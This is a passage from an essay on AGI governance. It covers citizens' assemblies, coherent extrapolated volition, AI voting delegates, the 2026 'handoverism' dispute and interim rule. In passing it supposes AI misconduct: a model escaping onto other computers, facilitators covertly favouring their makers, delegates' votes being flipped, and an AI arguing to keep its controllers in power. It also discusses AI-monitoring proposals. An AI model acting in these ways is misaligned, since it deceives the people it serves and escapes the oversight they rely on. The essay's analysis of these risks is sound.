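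Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes a British trial from early 2026 that combines a large consultation with a small deliberation. More than 1,200 residents of Camden, in London, said what mattered most to them in adult social care. Organisers then drew 41 of them by lot, to reflect the local population, for three online sessions. Other residents are due to comment on the group's ideas before it reaches its conclusions. The participants got on well, but several would have liked to see each other during the audio-only parts.

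The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI tools can extend deliberation beyond samples of tens or hundreds of people. These tools can summarise a hundred thousand comments, but the commenters have not heard each other's arguments, so they miss most of the benefit of an assembly.

Landemore's answer is to proceed in stages, because she would prefer assemblies in every country but doubts that there is time. Her plan has three tiers:

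1. Companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, and AI models draft a global constitution from the answers within months.
2. People from around the world discuss and correct the draft online, with AI facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a world assembly that can approve, change or replace the text. The UN would ideally convene it.

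A weakness of the first tier is that the companies that want to build AGI would collect the answers and supply the models that interpret them. OpenAI, Google and Meta do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so about a sixth of humanity would be largely missing. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared the answers of 25 leading models with survey answers from 88 countries. The models' answers were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or individualist than those of any society in the survey. She suggests having several models debate, which would leave a record of where they disagreed, but notes that a few companies would still control them all.

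### Nobody authorised the members

The philosopher Cristina Lafont accepts that a group chosen by lot may resemble the public when it first meets. But deliberation is supposed to change the members' minds, and the rest of the public has not deliberated. If 40% of people favour a pause in AI development, and 70% of the assembly does after three weekends of evidence, the assembly now disagrees with most of the people it stands for. Those people did not choose its members, cannot remove them and cannot know whether they would have changed their own minds too. Lafont calls asking them to accept the verdict anyway a demand for blind deference.

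In Pitkin's terms, the members resemble the public, but the public has not authorised them. Landemore replies that most early democratic constitutions were written by men only, and that later generations corrected the exclusion of women without throwing the constitutions away. This is a fair defence of starting with an imperfect process, but it is much less reassuring for AGI, because the correction took generations and an AGI project might make its early decisions irreversible.

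A better reply is that voters can authorise the result. Irish voters approved the abortion recommendation, but in March 2024 they rejected two changes to the constitution, on family and care, that followed from another citizens' assembly. The government had not used that assembly's wording, so voters may have rejected the government's text rather than the assembly's idea. Either way, voters made the final decision. There is no worldwide referendum, so a global assembly would need either referendums in many countries or the consent of their governments, some of which are dictatorships.

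Lafont would keep assemblies, but have them advise the public or alert it when politicians ignore what informed people want. Such an assembly needs less authorisation, since people can disagree with it. The change from 40% to 70% would then be a reason for everyone else to look at the evidence. Tang likewise wants local meetings for the great majority whom the lottery does not pick.

### Who sets the agenda, and who advises?

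Whoever writes an assembly's question can decide much of the answer. The Global Assembly's organisers asked how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively, which assumed there was a crisis. If an assembly were asked how society should share the benefits of AGI, it could not easily reply that nobody should build it.

Even apparent consensus depends on what organisers ask. *Recursive Public*, a project by the civic technology group vTaiwan for OpenAI's 2023 programme, found that 307 of 389 statements about priorities for AI governance won at least 70% agreement. Young people who voted on 51 statements about regional and cultural differences reached that level on only two. Organisers can therefore make the public look united or divided by choosing whether to ask about general goals or culture.

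In the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent council of 24 citizens chosen by lot picks the topics for citizens' assemblies, so politicians do not control the agenda alone. A world assembly could have a similar council and let assembly members call their own expert witnesses.

Experts and lobbyists can still sway members. Bribing members before the lottery is hard because nobody knows who will be chosen, but once the names are public, a company needs to win over only 51 people in an assembly of 100. AI makes this easier. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 British adults in 2025 and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An AI facilitator that favoured its maker could sway members in the same way while appearing neutral.

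Organisers could run two or three separate assemblies on the same question, with different experts, facilitators and AI systems. If bad luck in the draw were the only source of error, and one assembly of 100 had a 13% chance of getting the majority wrong, the chance that two assemblies both got it wrong would be about 2%. Agreement between assemblies that had heard different experts would also suggest that no single adviser had decided the result, unless every expert came from the same few laboratories. If the assemblies disagreed, the public would at least learn that the answer depended on who gave the advice.

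### An assembly cannot make anyone obey

Landemore expects a global AI constitution to bind governments as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court can enforce the declaration, but governments and campaigners cite it, and violators lose some of their reputation. She adds that countries and companies that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or chips. Other countries could cut off a small state's chips, but this threat is weakest against the United States, whose participation matters most and whose companies design most of the advanced chips.

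The Universal Declaration also took decades to gain influence, as Landemore herself says, and many signatories violate it daily. If AGI arrives within a few years, concern for its reputation alone is unlikely to stop a government that thinks it is about to win.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, Farrell and the political scientist Hahrie Han also argue that research on AI and democracy relies too much on lotteries and deliberation and neglects lasting publics. An assembly disbands after a few weekends, while companies, parties and unions remain and can fight for what they want. Once Macron's government began to weaken the French assembly's proposals, its members could do little more than give the government low marks.

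An assembly could instead rely on a state's power. In Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposes a council of 100 Americans who would take a three-month course on AI and then serve two-year terms. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from a set of drafts, and the federal government would favour models that follow them when it buys AI. This would give companies a commercial reason to care about the council's choice. But the leading laboratories would write most of the drafts, federal officials would help select the course material, and Congress or the president could end the arrangement. The members would also represent only Americans.

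Some decisions are unsuitable for any assembly. The Global Assembly took about ten weeks, but people may have only hours to respond to a model that has escaped onto other computers. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a forum post from August 2026, proposes that assemblies decide in advance what society values and how much risk it will accept, and later review whether institutions acted accordingly. Experts and officials would handle emergencies and secret information in between. Only governments could require developers to wait for the review before taking the next major step, but such a rule could let the assembly slow them down without understanding every technical detail.

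## Could an AI work out what humanity wants?

Elections, share sales and lotteries all leave some people out, and each gives decisions to someone who may judge differently from the people affected. Another idea is to have a capable AI infer what people would want, instead of letting any existing body represent humanity. In principle, the AI could consider everyone, including children, stateless people and those whose rulers silence them.

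### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the dangers of advanced AI, set out the best-known proposal for having an AI work out what humanity wants in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). By a person's volition he means roughly what she would choose if she understood her situation. Suppose a man wants a diamond and picks box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. His volition was to pick box B.

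Under Yudkowsky's proposal, a superintelligence would work in four steps:

1. It starts with everyone alive and models how each person thinks.
2. It works out what they would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together.
3. It judges how far to trust each result. Yudkowsky asks how uncertain the prediction is ("spread"), how much the person's wishes contradict one another ("muddle"), and how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now ("distance").
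4. It acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree and few strongly oppose them. Blocking an action takes less agreement than approving one, and an action that would push the future into a narrow range of outcomes needs the most.

The AI might find that nearly everyone would want it to prevent human extinction, but that people would still disagree about religion. It would then prevent extinction and leave religion alone. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point, not a permanent government. If people would want some other arrangement, the AI could set it up and withdraw.

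One of his reasons is that a neutral target removes a motive to fight. If the first superintelligence will impose its builders' values, every other group has a reason to stop them or to build one first. If it will serve everyone equally, it matters much less who builds it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist who might both accept the procedure, since each believes that people who knew more would come to agree with him.

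Each side expects the neutral procedure to favour it, and they cannot both be right. Their agreement rests on that mistake and might end if someone predicted the result. The builders would also have to prove to their rivals that the AI follows the procedure, which is no easier than proving that it follows any other specification.

### Who decides what people would have wanted?

Bostrom is sympathetic to the proposal but points out that somebody has to settle its details before the AI can carry it out. One such detail is the "extrapolation base", the set of individuals whose wishes count, which might include animals and future people. The AI cannot choose the base by consulting humanity's extrapolated wishes, because it needs a base to calculate them.

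Bostrom considers telling the AI to do whatever is morally right, which would remove the need to decide whose volition it should extrapolate. But the AI might discover that morality requires something terrible for us, such as giving up all our resources to beings that can be happier than we can. He therefore also considers telling the AI to choose, among the morally permissible options, the one that best fits humanity's extrapolated volition. Both proposals assume that there are moral facts the AI can discover.

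The method of extrapolation matters as much as the base. Suppose a woman values both loyalty to her family and fairness to strangers. If she hears the best arguments for fairness first, she may want to become more impartial and then find the arguments for loyalty weak. If she hears the arguments for loyalty first, she might end up more devoted to her family. Either way, she could become the person she wished she were, so the programmer's choice of order would decide which set of values the AI treats as hers.

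Better information may not make people agree, either. In the earlier example, three groups disagreed about pausing AGI because they feared different things, and they might still do so after centuries of thought. An AI that acts only where people agree would then do nothing about AGI, which would favour whichever developer was already ahead.

Nobody could check the AI's answer. Suppose the answer is that people who knew more would want to stop having children, and nearly everyone alive is horrified. The AI may have made a mistake, or it may have correctly predicted a wish that people cannot yet understand. No experiment could show which, because the better-informed people do not exist. Yudkowsky discussed a "Last Judge", a person who could look at the outcome and veto it but not change it. A veto would catch some disasters, but the judge would have the limited knowledge that the procedure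 is supposed to overcome.

Whoever writes the procedure still decides a great deal. They have less power than if they dictated values directly, provided they cannot foresee the result. But a developer with a powerful AI could run many versions and publish the one whose answer it liked. To prevent this, the developer would have to commit publicly to one version before running any. Yudkowsky later wrote that extrapolated volition was too complicated a goal for the first advanced AI.

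### A delegate for every citizen

A more modest plan gives each citizen a personal AI that votes or negotiates on her behalf. In the version described in *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025), each agent learns its owner's opinions, ethical intuitions and views on how to spend public money. All the agents read every bill and vote, so a country could have direct democracy without asking its citizens to study thousands of pages. The owner decides how much freedom to give her agent and can step in to vote herself. Changes to the constitution would follow a separate, harder procedure, so that a sudden swing in opinion could not remove basic rights.

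AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), a book excerpt, describes a way to limit an AI proxy's errors. The proxy guesses its owner's answer to a new question, checks the guess with her, and learns how often it needs to ask. Voters could then choose from a menu of policies instead of accepting or rejecting one text. They could also vote on AI separately from taxes and immigration, which a general election does not allow.

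A delegate could imitate its owner or improve on her. Lavi's agents mostly follow their owners' preferences but add expert knowledge, as a hired lawyer would. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay *Against Against Handover* describes a hypothetical "Parliament of Angels" whose members vote as their owners would if they were cleverer and better informed. This is extrapolated volition for one person at a time, and it has the same problem because an owner can detect a delegate's mistakes only if the delegate is meant to imitate her.

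#### How accurate are the imitations?

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model correctly predicted their answers to a standard social survey about 69% of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers about 81% of the time, so the model was 85% as accurate at predicting their answers as they were at repeating them.

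Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Twin-2K-500*. More than 2,000 Americans each answered about 500 questions, and the researchers used the answers to build "digital twins" of them. The twins predicted answers they had not seen with about 72% accuracy, compared with about 82% when people's own earlier answers were used to predict their later ones.

A larger test the same year, by many of the same researchers, was less encouraging. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, by Tianyi Peng and colleagues, compared people with their twins in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Detailed personal data helped the twins predict how people would rank relative to one another, but hardly helped them predict anyone's exact answer.

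Predictions can have high accuracy but low correlation. If 80% of people support a policy, a delegate that always predicts support will be right 80% of the time without using any information about its owner. It will be wrong about people with unusual views, who most need a delegate of their own. The models in these studies are older than today's, which may do better.

#### Errors that change the result

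Peng and colleagues found that twins were more accurate for people who were richer, better educated or politically moderate. In a 2024 study of proposals from Brazil's presidential election, Jairo Gudiño and colleagues found that models predicted liberal and university-educated participants better than others.

Such differences can reverse a vote. Suppose 55 people support a policy, 45 oppose it, and delegates vote for all of them.

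| How often delegates vote as their owners would | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 55 | 45 |
| 80% of the time for everyone | 53 | 47 |
| 90% for opponents, 70% for supporters | 43 | 57 |
| 90% for opponents, 80% for supporters | 48.5 | 51.5 |

If AI delegates misjudge a proposal's supporters and opponents equally often, their errors shrink the majority in favor but do not overturn it. If the supporters are mostly poor and the delegates understand poor people less well, the minority can win.

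The last row could also result from fraud. If delegates would normally be right 90% of the time for everyone, but the company running them secretly flipped one in ten of the supporters' votes, the policy would fail. No supporter would have good evidence of fraud, because everyone expects a delegate to make mistakes. An electoral authority could look for a pattern by asking a random sample of owners how they would have voted, but it would have to do this often and independently of the company.

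Lavi worries about outsiders too, since agents that get their information from digital media could fall for a disinformation campaign all at once. A database of every citizen's political views would also be valuable to a tyrant. Lavi replies that armies and banks already protect secrets online, and that people care less about political privacy than they used to. That would do little to reassure people whose governments imprison critics, and a worldwide system would have to include many of them.

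Delegates might also weaken the opinions they are supposed to represent. AI Frontiers argues that people form political preferences by learning, talking and arguing. If delegates do the arguing and report back, owners may come to accept their delegates' accounts of what they believe. A delegate's measured accuracy would then rise because its owner had adopted its account.

### The dispute over "handoverism"

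An AI delegate leaves its owner in charge, whereas handoverism is the view that AI should take over major decisions. A dispute over handoverism broke out in late 2026. Alexander considers it plausible and distinguishes it from "successionism", the belief that AIs should replace humans even against human interests. He thinks human interests come first, but that aligned AIs in positions of power might serve them better. On this view, the state is a service provider, and people should not insist on human legislators any more than on human refuse collectors.

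Alexander's best argument concerns coups. If AI soldiers take orders from the president, he can seize power whenever he likes, and requiring several officials to agree would still let them seize it together. Alexander would therefore align the soldiers to democracy instead of to any person. He calls this "Kemalist AI", apparently after the Turkish army, which regarded itself as the guardian of Atatürk's republic. That army's record is a warning, because in 1960 it overthrew an elected government, and the new regime hanged the former prime minister, Adnan Menderes. AI guardians would also have to judge when a leader had stopped being democratic, and people might have no way to correct them.

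Alexander's next step is to let an AI run for president. Voters would authorise it and could remove it at the next election, so it would have a better claim to represent them than an AI that a company installed. But he assumes an AI that cannot lie and whose only goal is to serve. Nobody can yet build such an AI or verify that one has these traits. An AI much cleverer than its opponents might also win by persuasion alone.

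#### The attack

Critics object even to benevolent AI rule. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, argues that optimistic visions of life after AGI leave little room for self-determination. She quotes an employee of a large AI company who disliked the prospect of permanent AI rule but saw no alternative and preferred it to everyone dying.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls that resignation a "silent consensus". He told a Harvard audience in October that people in the industry accept the outcome because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He explains how it could happen in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that he presents as his own view and not the company's. If companies run entirely by AI can beat companies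 slowed down by human managers, competition will lead owners to hand control to AI, even if nobody votes for it.

*Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile account of the lecture in the Harvard Salient, lists Ball's remedies, which include not building the most dangerous systems, restricting some knowledge about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. Ball preferred agreements and incentives to direct regulation, which he feared would drive development underground. The Salient objects that this could give a few companies a monopoly. In *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Decides?*, Parekh (2026) similarly thinks that control is more likely to pass to a few laboratories and governments than to an AI over the next decade.

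#### Amodei's denial

The dispute became a public quarrel between companies on 25 November. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills did not name her sources, so it is hard to tell how common the view is. Three days earlier, Alexandr Wang of Meta had written that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman had called losing all control of the future in exchange for a cure for cancer "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

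Amodei replied the same day that the claim was absurd. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always said it decides faster and better than democracy, and that the argument against them applies "word for word" to government by AI. He opposes handing over governance but has mixed views on automating tasks such as driving or designing drugs, which could save many lives. According to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*, he would consider limits on AI that builds its own successors and wants no single decision-maker to settle such questions. In early December, Mowshowitz confirmed that the denial matched Amodei's other public statements.

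The line between a task and governance is less clear than Amodei suggests. Mills notes that Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. Amodei offered this as one possibility, perhaps based on human values, but deciding who gets what is much of what governments do. In February he also said that society would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI. A hospital that lets AI choose which patients to treat first is also making a political decision when it automates that task.

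*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without making different products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). The charge is fair but also applies to Anthropic. The Straits Times reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code the company added in September.

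#### What would prevent a handover?

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI argues that alignment alone is not enough because even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control. The essay proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of four means the model is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. OpenAI has decided to publish its own figures, which would let outsiders follow its progress. But perplexity does not directly measure how well a system can persuade, plan or hack, which are the abilities that would put it beyond control.

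The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes using trusted AI systems to monitor others and keep misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. According to Mowshowitz, Barak accepts that this requires a cap on the speed of progress and does not know how to set or enforce one. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, wants governments to require reports on how much of AI development is automated.

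Mowshowitz thinks every plan for building superintelligence while keeping people in charge is either worse than a handover or unstable. The only real alternative he sees is not to build it. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon partly agrees, arguing that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that for decades the organisations that gave themselves over most fully to the technology have done best. If so, a company will keep its promise to leave humans in charge only as long as its rivals do the same. This makes the cap on progress, which nobody yet knows how to enforce, the most important part of Barak's and OpenAI's plans.

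### Temporary rule, with the permanent questions left for later

People who distrust both present institutions and AI rule can postpone the choice between them. Forethought proposes that the first AGI project should have an explicitly interim government, because designing an ideal one for the world after AGI is very hard and people would do it better after more thought, with advice from AGI and superintelligence. Intelsat's founders likewise used a temporary agreement. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a longer postponement, a "long reflection" in which humanity first protects itself from extinction and then takes its time deciding what it wants.

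An interim body needs a weaker mandate than a permanent one. It has to prevent disasters and keep options open, which it can do without anyone believing that it knows what humanity wants. Citizens could test AI delegates on minor questions for years before trusting them with major ones. They could also treat an estimate of people's extrapolated wishes as one piece of advice among many, which they would be free to reject.

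But some decisions cannot wait. If the interim body makes no rule about who may claim resources in space, the first country to get there may keep them. If it lets companies create billions of digital minds, later voters cannot simply undo that. The body would have to make temporary rules on such matters, and each rule would leave some people wanting to keep it.

#### Would temporary rulers step down?

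Some interim arrangements give way to permanent ones as planned. In 1993 South Africa's negotiators, most of whom had not been elected for the task, agreed an interim constitution and 34 principles for the final one. An elected assembly then wrote the final text. The Constitutional Court rejected the first version in 1996 for breaking some of the principles, and approved a corrected version that December. But in Pakistan, General Zia-ul-Haq took power in 1977, promised elections within 90 days, and was still president when he died in 1988.

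A temporary arrangement can also become permanent by agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep nuclear weapons while they negotiate disarmament, originally ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, although the five had not disarmed.

South Africa's rulers needed the other side because they could not govern or run the economy for long against the will of most of the population. Interim rulers with an obedient AGI might not need anyone else's cooperation. They would also control the AI that was supposed to advise everyone on the permanent arrangement, and it could give persuasive arguments for keeping them in power another five years. Lavi sees the same paradox in the delegate plan, which requires leaders to build a system that takes away their own power. Lavi answers with a form of Pascal's wager, in which the chance of this happening is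 small but would be zero if nobody developed the system.

The rules can make it more likely that shared control ends when its term does. Suppose nine members share control and, at the end of the term, each is equally likely to want to stay or leave, independently of the others. If the arrangement continues unless six vote to end it, the chance that it continues is about 75%. If it ends unless six vote to extend it, the chance falls to about 25%, even though the members are just as likely to want to stay.

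An expiry date on the interim body's power also has to bind whoever holds the AGI's weights. The specification could tell the AGI to stop obeying the body on a fixed day, but whoever holds the weights could remove that rule by retraining it. Besides the data centres that the Intelsat plan would give them, the other members would need AI advisers built by different developers, so that they did not have to rely on the body they were asking to step down. A short term would help by giving the interim body less time to make itself independent of everyone else, but it would also give humanity less time to decide what should replace it.
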